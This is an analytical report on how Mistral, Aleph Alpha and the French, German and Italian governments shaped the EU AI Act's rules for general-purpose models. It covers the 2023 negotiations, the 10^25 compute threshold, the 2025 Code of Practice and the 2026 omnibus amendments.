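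Suppose a developer spends €500,000 testing a model that 1,000 businesses use, or €500 per business. If each business had to run its own tests for €5,000, they would spend €5 million in total and still be unable to fix the problems they found. The firms could fairly reply that a bank has to test its own loan software anyway, whoever tested the underlying model. The saving therefore applies only to tests that would otherwise be the same for every business, which include most tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

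The last premise is that dependence on foreign models is itself a risk, one that a safety regulator would not consider. Mensch developed this argument at a French Senate hearing, which the Sénat's *Mistral AI : audition de M. Arthur Mensch* dates to 22 May. According to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he did not want to leave "the keys to this technology" to the four companies that had captured most of the value of technology in the last 20 years. He also spoke of the values that developers build into models. In 2026 he added that a country that imports all its digital services has nothing to bargain with, and that a supplier can cut off access. A month later, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

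Of the three premises, this one has held up best, but it is a less direct argument for lighter rules. It supports public funding at least as well, and both men emphasized funding in 2026. O called money the first obstacle to European sovereignty, and Mensch asked above all for public orders. In 2023 it was also unclear whether European rules would be much stricter than American ones. Bareis noted that, on the day the three ministers met in Rome, the US government issued an order requiring developers to notify it of safety tests on foundation models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

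### Claims of credit and signs of satisfaction

Stanislas Polu of Dust, who worked for neither champion, came closest to admitting influence. After the dinner at the Élysée, he credited his own advice with an announcement the president made the following week. His claim is easy to test in principle, because a president makes few announcements about AI in a week. It needs a second source, because appearing to influence the president helps a start-up founder with investors and customers.

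Mensch told Le Monde that the Act in its final form was "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called the current version "fine" and said that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". He didn't say whose work, so he may have meant his own lobbying, the German government's bargaining or the efforts of everyone involved. As chief executives, both men also had reason to tell customers that the new law was no threat.

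Both had argued against any rules for models, but the law contains some. They may have been willing to accept more regulation than they admitted in 2023. The threshold for the stricter duties may also have been high enough to reassure them, since GPT-4 was then the only system above it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Mensch's view changed little afterwards. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in March 2025 he still thought the Act was premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem.

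Macron was harsher about the deal in December than Mensch was once the text had settled. This is some evidence against the idea that the president merely spoke for the company, but it doesn't rule that out, because the details of the deal stayed unclear for weeks and Macron may have been reacting to a summary.

Mistral and the French government agreed on one specific point. Mensch said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets, and France asked for the protection of trade secrets when it approved the text in February 2024. Few French companies had models with secrets to protect, so this match is more suggestive of influence than the slogan about uses, though it does not show who took the point from whom.

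### The 2026 inquiry hearings

In May 2026, Mensch and O testified under oath on successive days before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. Neither said much about the 2023 negotiations, partly because members asked little about them.

Mensch mentioned the AI Act only in passing when he spoke on 12 May, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He listed it with data protection and copyright law as one of several texts that overlap but are not quite consistent. He said Mistral could cope, but a newcomer would be scared off and leave for the United States. He also rejected the idea that regulation could protect European start-ups from American competitors, saying that only solid companies can absorb the cost.

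He added that companies must lobby to have new rules applied in their favour, and that the Americans, who have far more lobbyists in Brussels, win. This is hard to reconcile with 2023, when three governments adopted a position that two small European companies had been defending. He may have been thinking of other laws, or of the final text, which kept binding duties.

He spoke more openly about Mistral's business with the state. He estimated that public orders made up about 20% of its software revenue, and French public orders about 10%. He said Mistral claims no say over how the French army uses its products, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. Nobody asked him about meetings with Macron or with the officials who wrote France's position, and he did not bring them up.

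O went further the next day. He said the original AI Act was balanced, and the Assemblée nationale's record shows that he blamed the change on a letter about systemic risks that Elon Musk had signed. After that letter, he said, the Commission "woke up" and decided to regulate large models. He argued that nobody regulates hammers, and that the law instead forbids hitting people with them. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. When she asked which articles caused trouble, he could not remember. He also said that developers need an authorisation once training passes a certain amount of computing, but the Act requires them to notify the Commission, a much lighter duty.

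Chatelain asked O whether he had been at Mistral when the negotiations ended, because people speak differently for a state and for a company. O denied that his position had changed and offered to send her quotations. He claimed that the rules he objected to dated only from September 2023, but they must be older, because his article attacked Parliament's version that May and the open letter he helped to start also came out well before September. His claim to consistency is stronger on the uses of AI. He told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the Act's high-risk rules, particularly for products aimed at children, although his new education company would have to follow them.

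He did not say whom he had approached in government on Mistral's behalf, and no member asked. But he did describe rules he could have accepted, which would place strong duties on companies in risky fields or on those with so many users that others depend on them. Spain had proposed a tier based on the number of users in October 2023, and a month later France, Germany and Italy rejected the tiered approach as a whole.

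## What happened to the safety provisions: drafts compared with the final law

The final AI Act puts its heavier safety duties on models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, far more than Mistral used for any model it released during the 2023 dispute. For developers below that threshold, the law is close to what France, Germany and Italy wanted. Developers above it face rules close to what Parliament wanted, but stricter on fines and incident reporting.

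### Four texts, duty by duty

The European Parliament's starting point was Article 28b of its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the amendments it adopted that June. The article would have required the provider of any foundation model to do seven things before release: reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of the training data, make the model safe and secure, limit its energy use, write instructions for companies that build on it, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

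The table compares Article 28b with Spain's drafts, the non-paper and Articles 51 to 56 and 101 of the final law. Spain's drafts changed during the autumn, so some cells give two versions.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spanish drafts, October and November 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | All models | Most capable or most widely used | Left to codes of conduct | Systemic-risk models |
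| Independent testing | All models, with outside experts as one possible method | October: vetted outside testers and auditors for the upper tiers. 28 November: no outsiders required | None; a model card could report red-teaming | Systemic-risk models, but the developer may do the testing |
| Data governance | All models: check sources and bias | Documentation and a public summary | None | Documentation and a public summary |
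| Incident reporting | None for models | 28 November: systemic-risk models | None | Systemic-risk models |
| Cybersecurity | All models | 28 November: systemic-risk models | Left to codes of conduct | Systemic-risk models |
| Open-source exemption | None | 28 November: a question to governments | Not mentioned | From documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | None | October: no number. 28 November: 10^26 | Opposed to tiers | 10^25 |
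| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Sanctions, amount not set | None at first | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Surprisingly, the final law allows larger fines than Parliament proposed, although Parliament is usually described as the side that lost. Parliament's proposed ceiling for foundation models was €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The final ceiling is 50% higher, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, and the Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

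The duty to report incidents also came from outside Parliament's text. Article 28b has no such duty for models, but Spain's draft of 28 November does, and it remained in the final law. Anyone who looks only at what was removed from Article 28b will miss this addition.

By contrast, the final law dropped Parliament's data governance duty, which would have required developers to examine their data sources for suitability and bias and to act on what they found. The law instead requires developers to document their training process and publish a summary of the content they used. The summary mostly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. Stanford CRFM had proposed keeping a data governance duty for the most influential models, but the negotiators did not adopt that either.

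### When the duties weakened

The November non-paper explains less of the change between the drafts and the final law than is commonly thought, because some duties had already gone from the text before the non-paper appeared.

Parliament gave up the idea of the same rules for every foundation model at the trilogue of 24 October, nearly four weeks before the non-paper, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), a version of Taylor Wessing's chronology. The French president and the German chancellor had already warned against strict rules that month, so Parliament's negotiators may have been giving way to resistance they expected. But they also had their own reason to accept tiered rules, since the heaviest duties would fall on the companies with the most powerful models.

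Parliament's text did not strictly require independent testing, since it asked for appropriate methods "such as" the involvement of independent experts. Spain's October proposal was the only one that clearly required developers to let outsiders attack their models. By 7 November, according to Akin Gump, Spain's draft allowed either internal or qualified external red teams. That change came at least two days before the governments openly opposed the tiered approach in the working party, though officials could have complained in private earlier.

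The final law requires developers to test systemic-risk models but doesn't require them to use outside testers. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must evaluate these models by standardised methods and carry out adversarial testing, or red-teaming. A recital mentions testing before first release and accepts either internal or independent external testing. Compulsory outside testing is the clearest loss among the safety provisions in Spain's October proposal.

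One change fits better with pressure from the three governments. Spain's text of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's version, still required the provider of every general-purpose model to evaluate it. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a working text of 6 December, limited that duty to systemic-risk models. France, Germany and Italy were still holding out between those dates. The change also helped Mistral directly, because the earlier wording would have covered even its smallest general-purpose models.

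Other changes in the same week went against the champions. The threshold fell from 10^26 operations to 10^25, and adversarial testing returned for models above it. The negotiators may have agreed to lighter rules for the lower tier in exchange for stricter rules on a larger upper tier. Parliament had little reason to fight for evaluation of all models, because by 27 November, Agence Europe reported, its negotiators wanted evaluation and testing only for models with systemic risk.

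Spain's draft would also have placed a model in the upper tier if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which counted as a significant impact on the market however little computing the model had used. That test was gone by 6 December. Its removal helped firms with modest models and many corporate customers, which is roughly what both champions hoped to become. In the final law, the number of users is only a factor the Commission can consider when it decides whether to designate a model.

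The definition of systemic risk, by contrast, became broader after 6 December. The working text required both a significant market impact from a model's reach and actual or foreseeable harm, such as to public health or fundamental rights. The final law accepts either. The risk must still be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which leaves out harms that smaller models can also cause.

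### The open-source exemption

Mistral published the weights of many of its models, so it stood to gain more than OpenAI from an exemption for open models. Parliament's draft exempted open-source components but not foundation models, as Open Future pointed out and Article 28b states explicitly.

The champions' side had asked for an exemption before the three governments acted. In a joint statement with Aleph Alpha on 24 October, the European AI Forum proposed a common set of obligations for all developers, including internal red-teaming. Developers who published their model, an account of its risks and training data, and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations.

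On 28 November, Spain asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open models without systemic risk. By 6 December the negotiators had drafted the exemption but had not settled its scope. The working text contains two overlapping versions, with brackets around the duty to have a copyright policy.

The final version is in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

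- to keep technical documentation for the authorities
- to give information to companies that build on the model
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training content

An open model is exempt from the first two. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on, and its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Not all of Mistral's larger models qualified. Large 2's licence, for example, limited free use to research and other non-commercial purposes.

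The provider of an open model below the threshold therefore has almost no safety duties. It has to respect copyright and cooperate with the authorities, but need not assess risks, test the model or keep a record of any tests. The documentation rules are lighter than those in the non-paper, in which France, Germany and Italy wanted a model card for each foundation model, with no exception for open ones. Mistral thus gained a documentation exemption that its own government had not asked for in writing.

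Model weights don't show outside researchers what the developer tested or which faults it knew about, although supporters of the exemption can argue that access to the weights partly replaces documentation. Arda counts the exemption among the Act's gaps. The danger is limited because the exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and the developer then owes every duty even if the weights are public.

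### Who got what

Scoring each provision 0 for no binding duty, 1 for a limited duty and 2 for a full duty gives a rough measure of preference attainment, which is how closely the outcome matches the demands. The scores involve judgement, and another reader might change one or two.

| | Parliament | Non-paper | Law, below the threshold | Law, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
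| Testing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data governance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Documentation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Registration | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fines | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from Parliament | | | 10 | 5 |
| Distance from the non-paper | | | 3 | 12 |

Each distance is the sum of the differences across the rows. For a closed model below the threshold, the law is 3 points from the non-paper and 10 from Parliament. For a systemic-risk model, it is 12 points from the non-paper and 5 from Parliament. Incident reporting, where the law went further than Parliament had, accounts for 2 of those 5 points.

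The three governments lost on the points they had stated most firmly. They opposed two tiers and any binding rules for models beyond a model card, but the law has both. It also provided for fines from the start, although they wanted sanctions only after repeated breaches and a further study. In return, they got codes that developers can use to show compliance, and a short list of duties for developers the size of their champions. If they cared about that short list, and opposed all binding rules as a bargaining position, they did well.

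Parliament's result depends just as much on the starting point. Compared with its June 2023 position, it lost the general duties on risk, data, security and testing for most models on the market. But it got nearly everything its negotiators demanded on 27 November, including the cybersecurity, evaluation and testing requirements for systemic-risk models.

The scores also give registration in a database the same weight as risk assessment, and they don't account for how many developers fall on each side of the line. The last column is the most relevant for a safety advocate who thinks that only the most powerful models can cause a catastrophe. The column before it is more relevant to someone worried about biased or unreliable models in ordinary use, who will be disappointed by the scores there.

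In the October statement, Aleph Alpha, one of Germany's national champions, accepted more safety duties than the final law contains, and far more than Germany proposed three weeks later. It agreed that closed models should undergo regular external red-teaming before release, by testers the AI Office had vetted, and independent checks afterwards. The law requires neither. Aleph Alpha also rejected a compute threshold as unrelated to risk, but the law includes one.

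That suggests Berlin didn't simply copy the firm's position, but it isn't conclusive. The signatories of the joint statement described it as a possible middle ground, and the firm took a harder line in its undated papers for the German government. The firm may have offered Brussels a compromise while asking Berlin for better terms.

American companies also got some of what they sought. Google (2023) wanted voluntary codes to settle how developers assess risks, which evaluations decide whether a model is covered, and how to reduce the risks. The law leaves much of the detail on assessment to codes, but not the threshold for covering a model, and the duties still apply to developers who don't join a code.

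### Were most binding obligations deleted?

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in March 2024 that most of the binding obligations proposed by Parliament had been deleted, leaving only transparency rules below the threshold. This is right for most models, judging by the seven duties in Article 28b. Of these, only the duty to write documentation clearly survives below the threshold. Risk reduction, data governance, safety and security, energy efficiency, quality management and registration are no longer general duties. Providers must also have a copyright policy, so "transparency" is a slightly too narrow label for what remains.

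The claim is too strong for systemic-risk models. The final law keeps requirements for risk assessment, documentation, evaluation and cybersecurity, but drops Parliament's demands for interpretability (how well people can understand how a model reaches its answers) and corrigibility (how readily they can correct it). It replaces registration with a duty to notify the Commission, which must publish a list of these models. Corporate Europe Observatory gave fundamental rights checks as its example of a deletion. Developers above the threshold must still consider harm to fundamental rights, but only when that harm counts as a systemic risk.

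The group also credits the French-German-Italian front with the result. That claim is much stronger for the duty to evaluate every model, which disappeared in the first week of December, than for the general duties on risk, which negotiators had already dropped from their plans before the non-paper.

The cost of the remaining duties to a small developer is uncertain. Stanford CRFM judged that most of the disclosures on its own basic list would add minimal cost, because developers already collect the information to run their business. It expected describing data and risks to add some cost, and it did not count the cost of legal staff. It could not confidently estimate the cost of the upper tier. If those estimates are roughly right, the duties kept for all developers were mostly inexpensive.

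### The arithmetic of 10^25

The law measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs on numbers. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust them.

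Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter, training it took 738 billion operations per token. The model therefore exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens.

| Parameters in use for each token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, like Mistral's first model | 238 trillion | 2,381 trillion |
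| 40 billion, an invented example | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| 123 billion, like Mistral Large 2 | 13.6 trillion | 136 trillion |

Mistral did not disclose how many tokens it used to train Mistral Large 2. The model would have reached the threshold at about 13.6 trillion, an ordinary amount by then. Meta used about 15 trillion for the largest of the Llama models it released in the same month. With that many tokens, Mistral Large 2 would have exceeded the threshold by about 11%, and with 10 trillion it would have stayed 26% below.

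The middle row shows how a developer can build a larger model and stay under the 10^25 threshold. Some models have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token, and the approximation counts only those in use. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time could be trained on 30 trillion tokens and still be under the threshold. However, the law counts cumulative computing, so later rounds of training count too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to calculate the total.

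Aleph Alpha's complaint about the threshold is partly right. In a joint statement with the European AI Forum, the company argued that the number of operations has no effect on the risk a model poses, and that lawmakers would have to keep updating the threshold. The first claim is overstated, because more computing has generally produced more capable models. But developers have also learned to get more out of the same computing, so a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations today can do things that needed far more a few years ago, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for that improvement. Its advantage, as Pinsent Masons notes, is that developers know in advance how many operations they will use, since training on this scale takes planning and a reserved supply of computers.

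### Was GPT-4 alone above the line?

Corporate Europe Observatory also wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world that met the threshold. Negotiators believed roughly this in late 2023, but it could only have been an estimate, because developers rarely publish their training compute. The claim was probably out of date within weeks of publication, if not already. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus that same month, and Compliance Kit's *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)*, a compliance firm's glossary, lists it among the systemic-risk models.

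A "handful of companies" had models above the threshold by December 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Compliance Kit counted about 25 such models worldwide in April 2026, but its count needs checking because the same entry puts GPT-4 at around 10^26 operations, several times the usual outside estimate. The claim that the threshold caught one model is therefore weak evidence of what the law covers now.

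Compliance Kit also includes Mistral Large 2 in its list, which is consistent with the arithmetic but doesn't prove that the Commission treats it as a systemic-risk model. Insurance Journal (2025) named Mistral with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as makers of "AI models with systemic risks and foundation models", without separating the two groups. The Commission's own list, which Article 52 requires it to publish and keep up to date (Taylor Wessing), would settle the matter. Until Mistral's models appear on such a list, or the company gives its own figures, the evidence supports only the conclusion that its largest models are probably above the threshold.

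### Did the threshold shield Mistral?

In 2023 the threshold protected Mistral by a wide margin. The company's first model would have needed 238 trillion training tokens to reach it, many times what any developer was using. People who wanted strict rules for the leading firms had their own reasons to spare challengers, so this protection was not a secret concession to one firm. Stanford CRFM quoted Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, who supported tiers because they would let "competitors to major AI companies" emerge "without onerous restrictions".

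The protection was also short-lived, because within three years Mistral could easily afford a training run that crossed the threshold. The Commission estimated that a run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. A €50 million run would have used nearly half of the €105 million that Mistral raised in its first funding round in 2023, but less than 2% of the €3 billion it raised in September 2026.

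The duties for systemic-risk models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than a year after Mistral released Large 2. If Large 2 was above the threshold, the threshold had stopped protecting Mistral's most powerful model before those duties applied. It still protects smaller models, and it benefits Aleph Alpha, which gave up competing to build the largest ones.

The threshold of 10^26 operations in Spain's draft of 28 November would have protected Mistral for much longer. A model the size of Large 2 would have reached it only after training on 136 trillion tokens. The final trilogue text therefore removed most of the protection that the Council had been offering, and Mistral's side lost on the provision with the greatest long-term value to the firm. France, the government closest to Mistral, was still trying to weaken the rules at the time.

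That loss may not be permanent. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026. Raising it as the leading models grow would once again exempt a developer some way behind them, so a champion now has more to gain from arguing for a higher threshold than from arguing about whether to have one.

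A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can also argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Mistral would have grounds to argue this, because the law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Mistral's models trail them. The Commission says it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate.

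### A weaker text and a less safe outcome

None of this shows that anyone is less safe. Removing a duty affects safety only if developers would have complied with it and behave differently without it. It makes no difference if a company would test every model thoroughly anyway, or would only have filed a meaningless form.

It is hard to guess how much the loss of the universal evaluation duty mattered. Stanford CRFM observed in its comments that developers already evaluate their models, because they need the results for business decisions and their customers expect them. That suggests the loss mattered little. But a business decision depends mainly on whether a model is good at its job, and a developer can know how well its model writes code without having checked whether it helps people break into computers.

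Evidence about conduct would have to come from developers just below the threshold, especially from Mistral's smaller models. Useful evidence would include how long each developer tested a model before release, who did the testing, what they found, and whether the developer delayed or changed the model as a result. Outside researchers could also run the same tests on models from both sides of the threshold to see how often each gives dangerous help.

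Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading because the largest developers had bigger safety teams before any law applied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of models below the threshold and 25% of models above it failed an outside safety test before August 2025, and that 35% and 10% failed afterwards. The gap would have grown from 15 to 25 percentage points. The duties might explain those extra 10 points, provided nothing else changed for only one group. Such a study is feasible for open models because their old versions remain available to test.

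Training records would also help show whether developers limited their training compute to avoid the duties. If many stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, they were probably avoiding the duties, though a common limit on money or chips could produce some of the same pattern. Incident reports are less useful than they look because only developers of systemic-risk models must file them. A smaller developer with no reported incidents may have a safe model or may have had no obligation to report.

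## The same firms in later EU negotiations: the Code of Practice and the 2026 amendments

Companies and governments kept negotiating over the AI Act after it became law in 2024. In 2025 a group of experts wrote the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties. In 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the Act through a law known as the AI omnibus. These later rounds are useful to compare with 2023 because they involved much the same champions and states but different rules. If Mistral could steer the French position in 2023, France's requests in the later rounds should also match what Mistral wanted.

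### How experts wrote the Code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code. Some 1,000 participants gave them feedback in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The experts wrote three drafts and missed their original deadline of May 2025, according to *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for model providers began to apply.

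The Code is voluntary and creates no new obligations. A provider that declines to sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those with the most advanced models. The copyright chapter has five measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). One is to respect the wishes of rights holders who don't want developers to collect their web pages.

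The Code differs from the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, because outside experts wrote it and a company that breaches the legal duties it covers can be fined.

### What the safety chapter requires

The European Commission describes the safety chapter as "state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks". A signatory with a systemic-risk model first writes a safety framework, which explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It must then examine four dangers for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. It tests the model, reduces the risks it finds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it sends a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission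 department that enforces these rules. It must also protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents, within days in the worst cases.

The chapter partly restores compulsory outside testing, which negotiators had removed from the Act in 2023. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless they have already assessed a model that is about as safe, or have searched and found nobody qualified. Spain's October 2023 proposal was stricter because the AI Office would have vetted the evaluators. The Code's main weakness is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge that standard, but it needs the staff and technical knowledge to do so.

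### Who lobbied on the Code

The best-documented lobbying came from American companies. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The two organisations used interviews and lobby papers, and concluded that technology companies had better access to the drafting than other participants and had weakened the text. Meta still refused to sign the final version, so any weakening did not satisfy the company.

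In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The US government also pressed the Commission to change the Code. The same month, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups accused these consultancies of conflicts of interest.

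These accounts have little to do with European champions. If American firms had privileged access, Mistral was at a disadvantage in Brussels, whatever its standing in Paris. Mistral met the Commission's digital department twice in early 2025, while the experts were at work. The official it met dealt with copyright, which suggests that Mistral cared about the copyright chapter, but the subject of the meetings does not show what the company asked for. There is no comparable evidence that Mistral tried to weaken the safety chapter.

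### The delay letter and Mistral's signature

There is better evidence that Mistral wanted the rules postponed. In an open letter in early July 2025, more than 40 business leaders, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models due in August 2025, so model providers would have had no duties until August 2027. The Commission refused to delay the rules "at this time", as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported, but it later reconsidered.

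Mistral agreed to sign the Code within days of the letter, sooner than its larger rivals. A day after publication, Google and Meta had not decided and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

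The Commission's list of Code of Practice signatories had 21 full signatories in September 2026. Three of them, Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb, are Italian. Italy therefore has model developers of its own, though none with Mistral's prominence.

Mistral's request for a delay was consistent with its later decision to sign. Once the Commission had refused the delay, the Act would bind Mistral in August whether or not it signed, and the company could choose only how to show compliance. A provider that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office in its own way, which is harder for Mistral, with its small compliance team, than for Meta. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

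Mistral also had commercial reasons to sign the code. It sells itself to public bodies as the European alternative to American suppliers, and some of those customers would have found it odd if it had rejected a European code. Signing also imposed a fairly small burden, because the safety chapter applies at most to Mistral's largest models.

The signature is therefore weak evidence of whether Mistral likes the rules. It is more useful for judging the warnings of 2023, when Cédric O called Parliament's version of the Act a de facto ban. Mistral later accepted a code with testing, outside evaluators and incident reports. The final law is milder than the version O attacked, so he may have been right about that version. But the duties that remained did not stop Mistral from growing or finding investors.

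### How the AI omnibus delayed the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed a delay four months after refusing one. It published the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package to simplify EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. The day before, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany had called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. That call came too late to shape the proposal, but Germany had sent a position paper on 23 October, and officials in the two capitals had surely talked to the Commission before the summit.

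The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start a few months after it had confirmed that technical standards and guidance were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Many governments found this too unpredictable for companies, and the Council made the two deadlines fixed start dates instead. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, five weeks before the high-risk rules were originally due to take effect.

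| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as software for screening job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
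| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

The business leaders had asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and no delay for general-purpose models. Most of them did reasonably well, because their companies use AI or build it into products. Mistral gained the least because its main business is making models.

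The omnibus tightened some parts of the Act and loosened others. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, lists a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. However, machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, and the Commission can limit the Act's reach where the law for another sector already has similar requirements.

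In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the whole package was largely the result of lobbying by the major technology companies, according to *EU*, the Business and Human Rights Centre's record of the dispute. The centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond, and none did. These companies had the means to lobby, since SOMO found that technology firms now have a larger lobbying presence in the EU than finance, energy or chemicals. But the claim may be stronger for the package's changes to data protection and other laws than for its changes to the AI Act, because lawmakers did not delay the AI Act provisions that bind the largest model developers most directly.

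### What France and Germany asked for

In February 2026, 21 governments sent written comments on a draft by Cyprus, which then chaired the Council of the EU. The Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compiles the comments in 167 pages. Officials wrote them for one another and included exact wording, so they are a better guide to what a government wanted than a summit speech.

France asked for one change that would clearly have helped Mistral, an increase in the threshold for systemic-risk models from 10^25 to 10^26 training operations. It argued that the current figure no longer reflects the state of the art and puts heavy duties on models with no "proven systemic risk". Mistral Large 2, which is probably above the current threshold, would fall well below the new one. None of the other 20 governments made the same request.

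The Act's requirement to keep the threshold up to date supports France's case. But France did not address the main objection, that developers now need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model.

This demand is narrower than the one France made in 2023, and it is the kind of exemption a government with a national champion has most reason to seek. The request is hard to attribute to the largest American firms, because their best models would probably have stayed above the threshold.

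Still, French officials could have taken the number from Spain's draft of November 2023 rather than from Mistral. France may simply have tried to recover something the governments had lost in the final talks with Parliament.

France also wanted to keep a say over codes of practice. Under the Act, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, which requires it to put the text to a committee of national officials. The Commission proposed to drop this step and assess codes itself, with advice from a board of member states. France expressed "a strong reservation" and wrote that only implementing acts guaranteed governments effective control. A vote on the Code could help France protect Mistral in future, but a general wish for national control explains the request at least as well. France used the same argument about a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, in which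 Mistral has no special stake.

Germany did not ask for a higher threshold. Its comments on models dealt mainly with the companies that adapt them:

- A company that fine-tunes someone else's model, meaning that it trains the model further for its own purposes, should count as the provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the line would be at 3 × 10^24.
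- A company should not become a provider merely by sharing a model within its own corporate group.
- Researchers who publish a general-purpose model openly should not count as placing it on the market.

The Commission had already used the one-third rule in its 2025 guidelines, so Germany was mostly asking for legal certainty. The research exemption could have changed more because, unlike the Act's existing exemption for open models, it had no exception for systemic risk. Read literally, it could have freed even a very powerful model from the duties if researchers released it openly.

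The first two requests suit SAP, Bosch and thousands of other companies that customise models. They may also suit Aleph Alpha, but nothing in them is specific to one firm. Most of Germany's other comments concerned machinery, medical devices and banks.

By 2026, Aleph Alpha had stopped building the largest models, and Germany no longer resisted special oversight of companies that do. Germany even wrote that the AI Office should supervise the AI systems of companies with systemic-risk models. This shift would be expected if Aleph Alpha had driven Germany's opposition in 2023, but Germany also had a new government from May 2025, without the liberal FDP, and the duties were already law. Any of these changes could have led to the same comments.

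Italy, the third signatory of the 2023 non-paper, made no requests about model thresholds. It was more concerned about test environments, the registration of AI systems and the AI Office's inspection powers.

### The AI Office's powers

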